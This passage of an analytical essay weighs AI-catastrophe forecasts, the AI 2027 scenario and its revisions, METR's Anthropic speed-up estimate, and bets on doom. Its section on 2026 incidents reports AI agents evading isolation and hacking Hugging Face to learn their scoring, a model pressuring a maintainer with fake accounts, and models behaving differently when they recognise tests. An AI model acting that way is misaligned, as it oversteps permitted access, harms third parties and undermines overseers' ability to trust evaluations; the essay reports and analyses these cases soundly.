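Only the first of these is a confident prediction of catastrophe whose date has passed, and it wasn't about AI. The GPT-2 warning was a false alarm, but it concerned people misusing a text generator, not a machine takeover. In March 2023 an open letter called on laboratories to stop training anything more powerful than GPT-4 for six months, on the grounds that nobody could reliably control such systems. It didn't predict that the next one would kill anyone.

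A decade without catastrophe is strong evidence against warners who were nearly certain of an early date, but weak evidence against people like Hubinger. A listener might start out thinking that a warner and a sceptic who sees no danger are equally likely to be right. If the warner gave a 10 percent chance of catastrophe within ten years and none happens, the listener should still be 47 percent confident in the warner. If the warner gave a 95 percent chance, that confidence should fall to about 5 percent.

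deBoer makes a broader version of the charge in *The Rage of the AI Guy*, arguing that every earlier prophet of the end was wrong and that each believed he was smarter than those before him. The record is real, but it is an extreme case of survivorship bias, because nobody would be alive to write about a correct prediction of human extinction. The bias doesn't make the prophets any more credible, but it means critics should rely on cases where a warning could come true and leave witnesses.

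When Canadian members of parliament asked Malo Bourgon, who runs MIRI, about past warnings over technology, he agreed that many of the people who gave them were wrong, according to the transcript on openparliament.ca. But he said that nuclear weapons had turned out to be real and that governments treat them very differently from the internet. He argued that AI is different in kind because it could automate the process of automation itself. That is a reason to look at AI separately, though people also said earlier technologies were different in kind.

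### Whether the industry invented the danger

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic, saying that it and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". His colleague Hubinger supported him, and Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel prize for his work on AI, told the BBC that Hubinger's estimate was "not unreasonable". The columnist Philip Ball was dismayed that so few journalists asked where such claims come from. In *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, he argues that the AI industry imposed the story and cultivated a myth of brilliant men whose inventions nobody else can understand, in which the danger of the product proves their genius.

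Sociologist Alex Hanna and linguist Emily Bender (2025) point out in *The Myth of AGI* that AGI, the goal the companies say they are pursuing, has no agreed meaning, and that people tend to define it in ways that suit their own finances. They think the term helps technology companies collect billions in investment and public money while avoiding accountability.

The history doesn't fit the claim that the industry invented the danger. Yudkowsky was warning about AI long before OpenAI existed, and Bostrom published his book in 2014, as Ball himself notes. The 2015 conference that Matthews mocked took place months before OpenAI was founded. MIRI doesn't sell AI, and its leaders want companies to stop building it. Coxon gave up his job before speaking, and Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak more freely.

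Ball has a stronger case when he says that the companies have since used the story and that the public has few ways to question it. That is a reason to give a company's own warnings less weight, though a company can profit from a warning that is true. In *Minimum Standards for Taking AI Seriously*, the journalist Hamilton Nolan, who says that Anthropic used his book without permission to train its models, still thinks motives are beside the point and separates his anger at the executives from the question of what people should reasonably fear.

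### What the incidents of 2026 add

Until 2026, most evidence about dangerous AI behaviour came from artificial tests. That July, some of the AI agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. Their main aim seemed to be to learn how the evaluation scored them.

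In the same month the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran an exercise in which Claude Mythos 5 had internet access and its cybersecurity safeguards were turned off. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that no harm resulted. The institute's researchers then replayed the scenario and told the model that the target was a real, unrelated person. It attacked just as often, although when asked separately it often said that such an attack would be harmful. Anthropic called the conduct "a severe form of dishonesty" in *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (October 2026).

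These events bear directly on some parts of the danger claim. The warners had said that capable systems would do things their makers didn't intend, and that knowing right from wrong wouldn't be enough to stop them. Both incidents are examples. The warners had also argued that a system could be dangerous without wanting power for its own sake, because access and resources are useful for almost any goal. The agents that attacked Hugging Face broke into another organisation's computers for a mundane purpose, to get information about their scores.

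The incidents are much weaker evidence about whether AI could take lasting control, or whether people could stop it. In both cases investigators found out what had happened and published it. Both incidents took place in tests of hacking ability, where the task itself strongly implies that the testers want the model to hack. The sceptics in the 2023 study had said they would become more worried if an AI proved able to copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down, and a break-in shows less than that.

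Suppose someone gave the danger claim a 10 percent chance before 2026, and thought incidents like these were 80 percent likely if it was true and 30 percent likely if it was false, since software often misbehaves under test. She should now give the claim about a 23 percent chance. Someone who thought the incidents were nearly certain whether or not the claim was true should hardly change her estimate. Much of the argument since July has been about which of these people is right. Sharp (2026), in *Some of All Fears*, thinks that anxiety about AI is rational but that the discussion that September was "absurd and irresponsible". The AI veteran Jerry Kaplan told the editor of Quillette that he still believes the doomers are wrong (Lehmann (2026), in *AI Doomers Are Wrong, Says AI Veteran Jerry Kaplan*). The psychologist Steven Pinker gave his reasons for thinking AI less dangerous than the warners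 say. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, answered them after calling Pinker's writing on the subject "dishonorable".

Other evidence counts against the warnings. The UK institute found that newer Claude models attacked less often, but they also said more often that they were being tested, so some of the improvement may come from recognising the test. Most current AIs behave well in ordinary use, and Patel reports that Kokotajlo and Erdil disagreed about how much this shows. This behaviour is good evidence about systems that people can still supervise and correct, but the warners fear systems that greatly outnumber and outthink their supervisors, and no such systems exist to observe.

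### Whether the warnings made things worse

The community's remedies have the weakest record of all its claims. In 1999 Yudkowsky's answer to nanotechnology was to build a friendly AI as fast as possible. In 2025 he and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Nobody has produced the provably friendly design that Goertzel described. Companies train models on huge amounts of text and feedback, and nobody can prove how such a model will behave. In 2024 MIRI turned from technical research to persuading the public and governments.

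Some critics go further and say that the warners sped up what they feared. In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, wrote on Twitter that Yudkowsky had done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else, by interesting people in it and helping DeepMind find funding. Altman had a motive to say this about a critic, but other facts also support the claim. Musk sat on the panel about AI takeover in 2015 and co-founded OpenAI that December. Olah, whose foresight Matthews admires, co-founded the company that Coxon accuses of racing. The advisers who wanted secrecy in 2018 feared this effect.

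The warnings about AI may have drawn talent and money into building it, though it is impossible to say how much difference this made. Google was already investing heavily in deep learning by 2015, and cheaper chips would have tempted other companies. The warnings also recruited some of the people who built the field of AI safety, which might otherwise be smaller and younger. But the possibility complicates the forecasters' record on capabilities, because they may have helped bring about the progress they now get credit for predicting. The Y2K warnings, by contrast, may have prevented some of what they predicted.

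## AI 2027: a dated forecast revised in public

Unlike Yudkowsky and Hanson, Daniel Kokotajlo has twice published predictions that others could score. His August 2021 blog post, "What 2026 Looks Like", described the next five years of AI year by year. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a month-by-month story in which AI surpasses people at almost everything by the end of 2027. Kokotajlo and his coauthors have since publicly moved their dates several times, first later and then earlier.

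### The 2021 essay

Kokotajlo wrote "What 2026 Looks Like" more than a year before ChatGPT came out, when hardly anyone outside research had talked to an AI. In *Introducing AI 2027* on Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander lists three errors in it but writes that a reader who didn't check the date might take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the years that followed.

| What Kokotajlo expected | What happened |
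|---|---|
| The US restricts chip exports to China in mid-2024 | It did so in late 2022 |
| AI first beats people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025 | It did so in late 2022 |
| AI-generated propaganda increases | No such rise had appeared by April 2025 |

Two of these events happened about two years earlier than Kokotajlo had predicted. The third error was about society, which futurists usually judge less well than technology.

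Alexander's verdict deserves less weight because he was helping Kokotajlo with *AI 2027* when he gave it. He also judged the essay on his general impression, without rules like Luu's. And people remember this essay because it turned out well, while they have forgotten other forecasts from 2021. Still, the essay was public and dated, so anyone can check it. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo in 2022. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*.

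### A title with a year in it

The story follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain. Its AI systems get better at programming through 2025 and 2026 and begin to speed up the company's own research. In early 2027 they take over nearly all the coding, and China steals one of the models. Each generation of AI then helps build the next one faster, and by the end of the year OpenBrain has an AI far better than the best people at every kind of thinking. The story has two endings. In one, the companies keep racing, and in 2030 AI kills most people with a biological weapon. In the other, OpenBrain slows down for a few months, switches to a safer design and gets lucky.

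Most of the authors did not expect events to move this fast. Kokotajlo's median for AGI was 2027 when the team began drafting and 2028 by the time they published. Eli Lifland, a superforecaster on the team, had a median of 2031. Alexander said they kept 2027 in the story because it was still Kokotajlo's modal (single most likely) year and because changing it would have been annoying. Lifland also says in the AXRP podcast interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that moving the story by a year or two would have taken a lot of work.

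A forecast's most likely year, its mode, can fall well before its median. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving before 2027, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028, 10 percent in 2029 and 45 percent later or never. Her most likely year is 2027, but she sees a 70 percent chance that AGI won't arrive by the end of that year. Her median is 2029, the year her cumulative probability passes 50 percent.

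Many readers took the title as a prediction that AGI would arrive in 2027. The authors were partly to blame. They had stressed their uncertainty in several places, but their website also called the scenario their "best guess", and they didn't display their medians prominently. Alexander had more accurately described the scenario as roughly an 80th-percentile case for speed, meaning he saw about a four in five chance of slower progress. In November 2025 the team added a note to the foreword explaining that 2027 had been the single most likely year and that their medians were somewhat later.

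### Later dates in 2025

During 2025 the authors moved their forecasts later. Kokotajlo's median for AGI went from 2028 in April to the end of 2029 in August, and to December 2030 by January 2026. Lifland's went from 2031 to the start of 2035. Kokotajlo cited better models and slightly slower progress than he had expected. Lifland cited corrections to the team's forecasting model and a study in which AI tools had slowed programmers down.

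In December 2025 the team published a new model for forecasting when companies would have an Automated Coder. The team defines this as AI so useful that a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using it for software. Kokotajlo's median forecast was late 2029 and Lifland's was early 2032.

Several newspapers, including the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*, then reported that the team had backed down. In January the team published a clarification saying that some articles had implied it was once confident about 2027, and that others had exaggerated the change by comparing the old modal year with a new median. Several had also mistaken the default date on the team's website, which came from Lifland's settings, for Kokotajlo's own view. These corrections were fair, but the newspapers were right that the dates had moved back, by about two and a half years in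 Kokotajlo's case.

### The pace multiplier

Nobody can sensibly mark a story like *AI 2027* as simply true or false, since it contains so many details that at least some will be wrong. Lifland says the team chose details that were unlikely taken one at a time, such as the exact goals the AI would have, because any specific choice would be. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, therefore asked how fast the world was moving compared with the story. They expressed the answer as a pace multiplier:

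pace = time the scenario takes to reach a point ÷ time the world takes to reach it

OpenAI was worth $300 billion when *AI 2027* came out in April 2025. In the story, a company reaches $500 billion two months later, in June. OpenAI reached that value by October, after six months, so on this measure its pace was about one third of the story's.

AI 2027 predicted that OpenAI's annualized revenue would reach $18 billion, and it reached about $20 billion. AI 2027 also predicted a score of 85 percent on the software test SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best was 74.5 percent. Across all the quantitative measures, Lifland and Kokotajlo estimated that progress was running at roughly 65 percent of the predicted pace. Averaging individual predictions instead of groups of related ones would have given 75 percent, or 84 percent using the median. They explained why they chose the less flattering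 method. By July 2026, more data had raised their estimate to about 75 percent.

In AI 2027, AI takes over coding at about the start of 2027, 21 months after publication, and reaches superintelligence at the end of that year, after 33 months. At 65 percent of that pace, AI would take over coding after 21 ÷ 0.65, or about 32 months, in December 2027, and reach superintelligence after 51 months, in mid-2029. At 75 percent, the dates would be August 2027 and December 2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo thought the real dates would be later than the 65 percent figures, from mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they expected companies' computing power and staff to grow more slowly.

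An outside review, *Checking in on AI-2027*, found that everything the scenario had placed in August 2025 had essentially happened by the end of September. That one-month delay means events took six months instead of five, or 83 percent of the predicted pace. The reviewer acknowledges that these early predictions were the easiest to verify.

The multiplier also averages together very different things. The newsletter Second Thoughts objected that the 65 percent came mainly from benchmark scores and data-centre construction. The authors' own figures put progress on the measure that matters most to the story, how much AI speeds up writing software, at only 17 percent of what they had predicted. One author replied that AI companies' revenue had since overtaken the forecast. That is a good answer to the claim that AI was useful only on tests, since customers don't pay for benchmark scores, but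 it doesn't show that AI is speeding up the building of AI, which the story depends on.

### How the dates came out of the model

The early forecasts relied on METR's measure of the longest software task an AI can complete. The forecasters estimated how long a task AI must manage before it can replace programmers, and how quickly that length was doubling. Their August 2026 update, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026), admits that this method has "huge weaknesses". It isn't clear what task length would be enough, or whether any length would. People also disagree about whether the doublings will speed up.

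The second disagreement, over whether doublings are getting faster, can change a forecast date by years. Suppose the length of task AI can complete must double ten more times. If each doubling takes four months, the wait is 40 months. If the first takes four months and each later one takes 10 percent less time than the one before, the wait is 26 months. For twenty doublings, the waits are 80 and 35 months. With the speedup, no number of doublings can take longer than 40 months, so the required task length hardly matters and the forecast depends almost entirely on whether the speedup is real.

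The graph that the authors shared in April 2025 also contained a mistake, because it showed a curve that the model had not produced. By early 2026, AI's task lengths were growing at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the real model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve on the graph. Comparison with the real model is the fairer test of the authors' reasoning, but since readers in 2025 had seen the graph, comparison with its curve is the fairer test of what the authors told the public.

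In April 2026, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an Automated Coder to mid-2028 and Lifland's to mid-2030, each about a year and a half earlier than before. They now thought the length of tasks AI could complete was doubling about every four months instead of every five and a half. Kokotajlo was also so impressed by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 that he lowered the task length he thought necessary from three years of work to one. That removed about 1.6 doublings, or six months at a steady pace, so about a third of his revision may have come from his impression of a single model.

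The August update added two other methods, one based on revenue and the other on coding uplift, which is how many times faster engineers work with AI's help. Kokotajlo estimated that uplift was 2, that it would have to reach 20 for the Automated Coder to arrive, and that the part above 1 was doubling every five months. Growing that part from 1 to 19 takes a little over four doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Surveys of Anthropic's staff suggested a doubling time of about three and a half months, which gives November 2027, though staff may overrate how much AI helps them. All three methods gave similar dates for Kokotajlo, which reassured the authors somewhat. But he chose the inputs for each, so the agreement partly reflects what he already believed.

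### A rival forecast

FutureSearch, a forecasting company, studied the team's model in 2025 and produced its own version. Its forecasters expected AI to surpass the best human programmers in 2032, because they thought research bottlenecks, commercial pressures and government intervention would slow the companies down. Kokotajlo and Lifland moved their own forecasts towards this date during 2025, then away from it in April 2026.

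FutureSearch's *AI 2027 Update* (2026) moved the company's own forecast only one year earlier, to 2031, although its author found parts of the story "scarily close" to events. The Pentagon starts contracting with the leading AI company in the story, and in July 2025 it signed a $200 million contract with Anthropic. The story also has an AI become a skilled hacker as a by-product of learning to code, and Anthropic described its Mythos model in much the same way. Other parallels were looser. OpenBrain, the story's AI company, pushes out individual employees who sympathise with AI safety, whereas the Pentagon blacklisted the whole of Anthropic. China is central to the story but had done little that the author could see. He concedes that he can't measure how many of the details came true.

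The disagreement is useful because both sides have given dates for similar milestones. Arrival in 2028 would be closer to the story's date, and 2030 would be closer to FutureSearch's.

### What METR found at Anthropic

On 10 November 2026, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive in 2027. By this they mean roughly an AI so capable that a company would rather rely on it alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. They also gave a 35 to 65 percent chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Three months earlier, Lifland's median for the Automated Coder, an easier milestone, was January 2030.

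The main reason was METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent eleven weeks examining the company's internal data and interviewed about fifteen of its staff. The team looked at an index that combines Anthropic's scores on many benchmarks. The index rose by about 15 points a year until October 2025 and by about 29 a year after that, according to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese report on the update. METR estimated a 1.9-fold speedup, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and guessed that AI had caused about 80 percent of the acceleration by October 2026.

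AI Futures used these figures to estimate how much AI alone was speeding up progress. Taking 80 percent of the extra speed of 0.9 gives about 0.7, so AI was making progress about 1.7 times as fast as it would otherwise have been. In *AI 2027*, AI provides that much help five months later. Even in Kokotajlo's version of the AI Futures model, the most aggressive one, a speed-up this large by November 2026 had less than a 4 percent chance.

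Someone who trusted the old model completely would have doubted METR instead. Suppose there was a 4 percent chance that the speed-up was real, and that METR would report one 60 percent of the time if it was real and 10 percent of the time if it wasn't. METR's report would then raise the chance to only 20 percent. The authors decided that their model was wrong, which was reasonable because METR had looked at the company's data and the model rested on guesses that they had revised repeatedly. But they haven't worked out what was wrong with it.

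Some of their new dates, ranging from July 2027 to mid-2028, come from simple extrapolations. They also reran the old model, kept only the runs that matched METR's estimate, and got a median of February 2027. That date deserves little weight because it comes from the extreme edge of a model that had just failed. The authors said they had published quickly and might have made errors, but thought these were unlikely to change the conclusion.

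Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why doubling the pace of AI progress is a bigger change than it sounds. Cotra now works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Progress comes from bigger training runs and better software, and AI mainly speeds up the software. If each had contributed half of the old pace, software would have to improve three times as fast to double the total. Researchers also need computers to run experiments, so tripling software progress takes much more than three times the labour, or about nine times if labour and experiments matter equally. Cotra roughly estimates that AI now makes Anthropic's researchers about ten times as productive, and staff have informally reported twelve times.

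### Reasons to doubt the estimate

Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying the details could help other AI developers. That reason is plausible, but without the evidence outsiders can't check METR's main conclusion. The 80 percent figure is a judgement that METR itself labelled a guess. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that one member of the METR team had declined a job offer from Anthropic. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

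The 1.9 also depends on how the analyst treats the benchmarks. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that other reasonable choices give anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that adding other companies' models lowers the figure to 1.4. Most of the benchmarks consist of well-defined tasks, and METR wasn't sure how far the gains extend to messier work. METR also found that AI could not yet make major contributions to the most important parts of training without human help.

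Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that AI accounts for less than half of the acceleration. METR had ruled out faster growth in the computing power used for training, but companies also use computing power to test ideas, and a company whose researchers suddenly get more done has a strong reason to buy more of it. In Tadepalli's formula, software progress depends on labour to the power 0.55 multiplied by experimental computing to the power 0.45. To make software progress 3.5 times as fast with the same experimental computing, AI would have to multiply labour by ten. If the company also triples its experimental computing, AI only has to multiply labour by four. If AI's share of the acceleration is below half, its speed-up is less than about 1.45, and the November forecast loses much of its support. But the argument depends on how much experimental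 computing Anthropic added.

METR examined only Anthropic, so its report can't show whether other companies are speeding up too. According to Bot Mutiny, METR saw two possible explanations for the drop to 1.4 when it included other companies' models. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been understated, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models.

Several well-known people changed their forecasts after METR's report. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, reports that the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel now expects superintelligence by 2030 and that Paul Christiano thinks an AI takeover is possible within a year. These changes add little independent evidence, since everyone was reacting to the same document.

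### Postponing or updating

When AI 2027's dates were still getting later, critics had accused its forecasters of postponing. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble*, a post from late 2025, complained that "AI 2027, which was actually AI 2028, is now AI 2029." It compared this to Elon Musk's claim, repeated almost every year since about 2018, that Tesla's cars were a year away from driving themselves. The author granted that moving a date can be reasonable, but thought that somebody who keeps doing it should question their basic assumptions.

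| Published | Milestone | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025 | AGI | 2028 | 2031 |
| December 2025 | Automated Coder | Late 2029 | Early 2032 |
| January 2026 | AGI | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | Automated Coder | Mid-2028 | Mid-2030 |
| August 2026 | Automated Coder | November 2027 | January 2030 |
| November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably 2027 | Probably 2027 |

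Judging by the numbers, the charge was fair in 2025. Kokotajlo's AGI date moved later by two and a half years in nine months, a slip rate of more than three years per year, which is worse than Kurzweil's on lifespans. But Kokotajlo's date has moved in both directions, while Musk's only moved later. It came forward from about 2070 in 2018 to 2027 in 2022, moved later in 2025, and came forward again in 2026. A forecaster who can predict that she will move her date later should move it now, so honest revisions shouldn't all go in one direction. Kokotajlo and his co-authors also published their reasons each time, so others can check whether a change followed from the evidence.

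Revising the dates in both directions doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate. The authors would also do this if they overreacted to each new result, moving the dates too much later after a slow year and too much earlier after a fast one. If they do overreact, their big revisions should tend to reverse, as the one in 2025 did, but one reversal is too few to tell whether they do.

### A forecast with a condition

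The November forecast assumes that nobody substantially and deliberately slows AI development. The August forecast assumed that companies would go as fast as was technically feasible, so the dates are not strictly comparable.

The condition matters because a slowdown has become a real possibility. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called on the industry to slow down because AI was increasingly building the next generation of AI. Christiano wants companies to pause until alignment and security are much better, and the AI Futures authors want a pause too. Suppose the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 is 70 percent without a slowdown and 10 percent with one, and that a slowdown is 40 percent likely. The overall chance is then 46 percent. Someone could therefore agree with the AI Futures authors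 that the milestone will "likely" arrive in 2027 without a slowdown, and still think it probably won't arrive that year.

If the companies do slow down and 2027 passes quietly, the forecast will go untested, and the quiet year won't count for or against it. A mild slowdown would be harder to judge, because the authors could call it substantial and their critics could call it trivial. The authors would have a reason to prefer the first description, just as the officials who had paid for Y2K repairs had a reason to credit the repairs for the calm.

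Some of the forecast can be tested before any of this happens. If AI's help with research compounds as forecast, Anthropic's progress should be well over twice its old rate by the spring of 2027, unless the company has already slowed down. If it is still about twice the old rate, or has fallen back, the case for 2027 will be much weaker.

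## Practices that keep a minority view open to correction

By the spring of 2027, anyone who can see Anthropic's figures will be able to check part of the AI Futures forecast. Few people with minority views give outsiders such an early test. The table compares nine of the earlier cases on six signs that might help an outsider judge a view before anyone knows the outcome. A dash means the sign doesn't apply or there is too little evidence to judge it.

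| Case | Dated or measurable claims | Outside grading | Evidence on the way | Revisions | Converts from outside | Treatment of critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semmelweis (right about washing) | Monthly death counts | None, since the ministry stopped the commission | On course | — | Hebra and Skoda | Felt persecuted, but tested an objection on rabbits |
| Wegener (right that continents move) | Speeds of drift | Failed on the speeds | Off course | — | Daly, Joly and Holmes | — |
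| Marshall and Warren (right) | A treatment trial | Passed | On course | — | Microbiologists | Marshall insulted some, but ran the trial |
| Pons and Fleischmann (never confirmed) | Heat that others could measure | Failed | Off course | — | A few laboratories | Supporters blamed the critics' technique |
| Camping (wrong) | A single day | Failed | None named | Later only | — | — |
| Ehrlich (wrong) | Many dates | Lost the bet with Simon | Off course | Hardly any | Many admirers | Accepted a critic's bet |
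| Peak-oil forecasters (wrong) | Many dates | Failed | On course until 2008, then off | Later, unless they gave up the idea | A banker and several journalists | Let sceptics join in |
| Zitron (wrong about the models) | Few dates | Nearly all wrong | Off course | Hardly any | Many readers | Says his thoroughness makes them look bad |
| AI Futures authors (undecided) | Many dates | Slower than predicted | Mostly on course | Both directions | Several, mostly after one METR report | Published corrections and reasons |

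The most useful sign was the evidence that arrived along the way. It favoured Semmelweis, Marshall and Warren, and went against Ehrlich, Zitron and cold fusion. But it was misleading about peak oil before 2008 and about Wegener, whom a careful judge in 1930 would have rated about the same as Pons and Fleischmann were rated in 1990.

Outside graders can judge only claims stated in a form they can check. Wegener's estimates of how fast continents drift were checkable and wrong, while his main claim, that continents move, was right but hard to test until the 1950s. An exact date is not evidence that a view is right either. Harold Camping predicted that the Rapture would happen on May 21, 2011, and it did not.

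Winning converts and treating critics politely were poor guides to whether a minority view was right. The peak-oil movement attracted outsiders and welcomed sceptics, while Marshall insulted some of his opponents. Converts are better evidence when they bring their own measurements, as Marshall's microbiologists did. Most people who joined the peak-oil movement had read the same production figures as everyone else.

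Nobody can test revision in both directions as a sign on the older cases, because only the AI Futures authors have published enough dates for anyone to judge it. Anyone who chooses signs after the outcomes are known will choose ones that seem to work, and those signs will probably do worse on new cases. The signs are mainly useful as habits that a group can adopt while it waits for the outcome.

### Betting on the end of the world

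A bet forces two people to agree on wording and a date. A pessimist who bets on human extinction can't collect after being proved right, so in January 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan, who had won all his previous bets, paid Eliezer Yudkowsky $100 in advance (Caplan 2017). Yudkowsky must pay back $200, adjusted for inflation, unless AI that humans don't control has ended the world before 2030. Caplan wins if any biological humans are still living on the Earth's surface at that point.

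The economist Scott Sumner asked how this bet differs from any other loan, since a mortgage wouldn't be repaid if the world ended either. He had a point. If a bank would lend Yudkowsky $100 at 3 percent above inflation, he would owe $147 after 13 years instead of $200, both adjusted for inflation, so he would do better with the bank whatever he believed about AI. Caplan called it mainly a bet that interest rates would stay below 5.5 percent after inflation, the rate at which money doubles in 13 years.

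The terms of the bet are also weak evidence of Caplan's confidence. If he could earn 3 percent elsewhere, he would expect to come out ahead as long as he put the combined chance of doom or of Yudkowsky failing to pay below 27 percent. Yudkowsky commented under Caplan's post that the bet did not necessarily represent a strong view. He had lost two bets worth thousands of dollars in 2016, and joked that he would use Caplan's winning streak to save the world.

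For nine years nobody else took Caplan's offer. Caplan (2026) reports in *Another End-of-the-World Bet* that he paid Greg Colburn $250, and that Colburn will owe him $500, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives until 2030. Because the money doubles in under four years, the real interest rate is about 19 percent a year or more. If Colburn could borrow more cheaply elsewhere, he would be paying the difference to make a point, as Hamilton suspected Simmons of doing with oil. *I bet Greg Colbourn 10 k€ that AI will not kill us* describes a larger bet, apparently with the same man, that ends in 2027.

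Caplan also says he has never met an AI pessimist who claimed to be borrowing heavily to enjoy the final years, and that people who took the view seriously would do so. This would be a fair test of Camping's followers, who turned down money they expected never to spend. But the typical worrier in the 2023 study of AI risk put the chance of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 to 25 percent. By that estimate, they have at least a 75 percent chance of needing a pension, so not borrowing heavily is consistent with their view.

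*You can't really bet on doom* adds that a pessimist can be right about the danger and still lose the bet. Someone who bets on collapse by 2030 loses the money if it comes in 2032. Spending one's savings on a bunker also makes it harder to persuade government ministers. The essay recommends betting on events that should come before the disaster, so that both sides live to see the result.

### Betting on milestones

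In 2021, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano disagreed about whether an AI could win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025. Christiano put the chance below 8 percent, and Yudkowsky put it above 16 percent. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano explains how much he thinks the result should matter.

Yudkowsky had given an AI gold medal twice the probability that Christiano had, so a gold should double a listener's odds that Yudkowsky was the better judge. Christiano called this one "bit" of credit. If no AI won gold, the odds should shift towards Christiano by only about 10 percent (92 ÷ 84), because both men had expected that result. Someone who had trusted them equally would then put the probability that Yudkowsky was the better judge at 67 percent after a gold, or the probability that Christiano was at 52 percent without one.

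In July 2025 the OpenAI researcher Alexander Wei announced that an experimental model had reached gold-medal level on that year's International Math Olympiad problems. Willison quotes him saying that it worked under the same time limits as the human contestants, with no tools or internet (*OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*, 2025). A betting market later resolved in favour of gold, reportedly with Christiano's agreement.

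The bet worked well as a procedure. Christiano had written down beforehand that a gold would raise his estimate of a sudden AI takeoff from 30 to 50 percent, so he couldn't easily dismiss the result. But he also warned that the bet tested his hunch about a field he had never worked in, and that it had little to do with his main dispute with Yudkowsky, over whether AI progress would be smooth. They had tried and failed to agree on a bet about that. Both men had thought gold unlikely, so the bet shows only which of them was less surprised.

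One bet moves the odds very little, as the Ehrlich–Simon re-run also showed. Ten wins on independent questions, each doubling the odds, would multiply them by about a thousand. But such questions can be hard to find, because people who disagree about the distant future often expect the same things next year.

In April 2022, Matthew Barnett and Tamay Besiroglu published *A concrete bet offer to those with short AGI timelines*, which listed seven milestones, including high scores on mathematics and general-knowledge tests, a robot that could reliably wash and stack dishes, and a training run costing a billion dollars. They offered to bet at even odds that no more than one would happen by 2026. They also offered a bet running to 2030, in which they would win $3,000 or lose $1,000.

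Barnett and Besiroglu were answering a post that had put the chance of dangerous AI within three to seven years above 30 percent. The 2030 bet made sense only for someone who thought at least two milestones were more than 75 percent likely, so a person could agree with the post and still reasonably decline. Barnett replied that good bets about AI are very hard to write. He conceded in March 2023 and Besiroglu conceded that December, years before either deadline. Barnett said that even people who expected slow progress should have seen that the bet was a poor one.

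By then Barnett had changed sides. ChatGPT had got a D on Caplan's labour economics exam, and Caplan wrote in *AI Bet!* that at least 95 percent of new technologies fall far short of their promise. Barnett bet him that an AI would do well on his exams by January 2029. GPT-4 soon got an A, Barnett reports in *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*. Caplan's base rate may be about right for new technologies in general, but it was a poor guide to a system whose exam results he could check every few months.

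### Stopping dates

A bet settles who pays, but it doesn't commit anyone to change course. *Consider chilling out in 2028*, a mid-2025 essay by a long-standing member of the community around the forum LessWrong, asks people worried about AI to pause and reconsider if the situation in January 2028 feels basically the same as it did when the essay appeared.

Its author compares the idea to a stop-loss order, a standing instruction to sell a share if it falls to a certain price. Investors choose the price in advance because they know they will find reasons to hold on later. The author suspects that some of the alarm about AI comes from personal distress, which makes danger seem to grow whatever happens, much as a Shepard tone seems to rise forever while it repeats. The author also thinks that decades of frightening people have exhausted them and may have made AI arrive sooner.

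The idea would have helped the peak-oil movement, whose local groups had no plan in case the shortage never came. But several readers objected to the 2028 date. One pointed out that most people with short timelines thought 2032 to 2037 the most likely period, so 2028 would be too early to test about 80 percent of the published forecasts. The arithmetic supports this objection. Suppose someone is 90 percent sure that a disaster is coming and thinks that, if it is, it has a 20 percent chance of arriving before 2028. If it hasn't arrived by then, her confidence should fall only to 88 percent. Another reader suggested 2032 or 2034, expecting growth in computing power to slow around 2030.

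Another reader pointed out that a missed date is evidence about timing but only weak evidence about how dangerous AI will be when it arrives. The clearest proof that the worry was needless would be a superintelligence that did no harm, but waiting for one means taking the risk that people were worried about. This argument is correct, but it would excuse any delay in the predicted arrival. The same reader named some milestones that would be reassuring, such as slow progress in AI methods despite widespread use of AI programmers.

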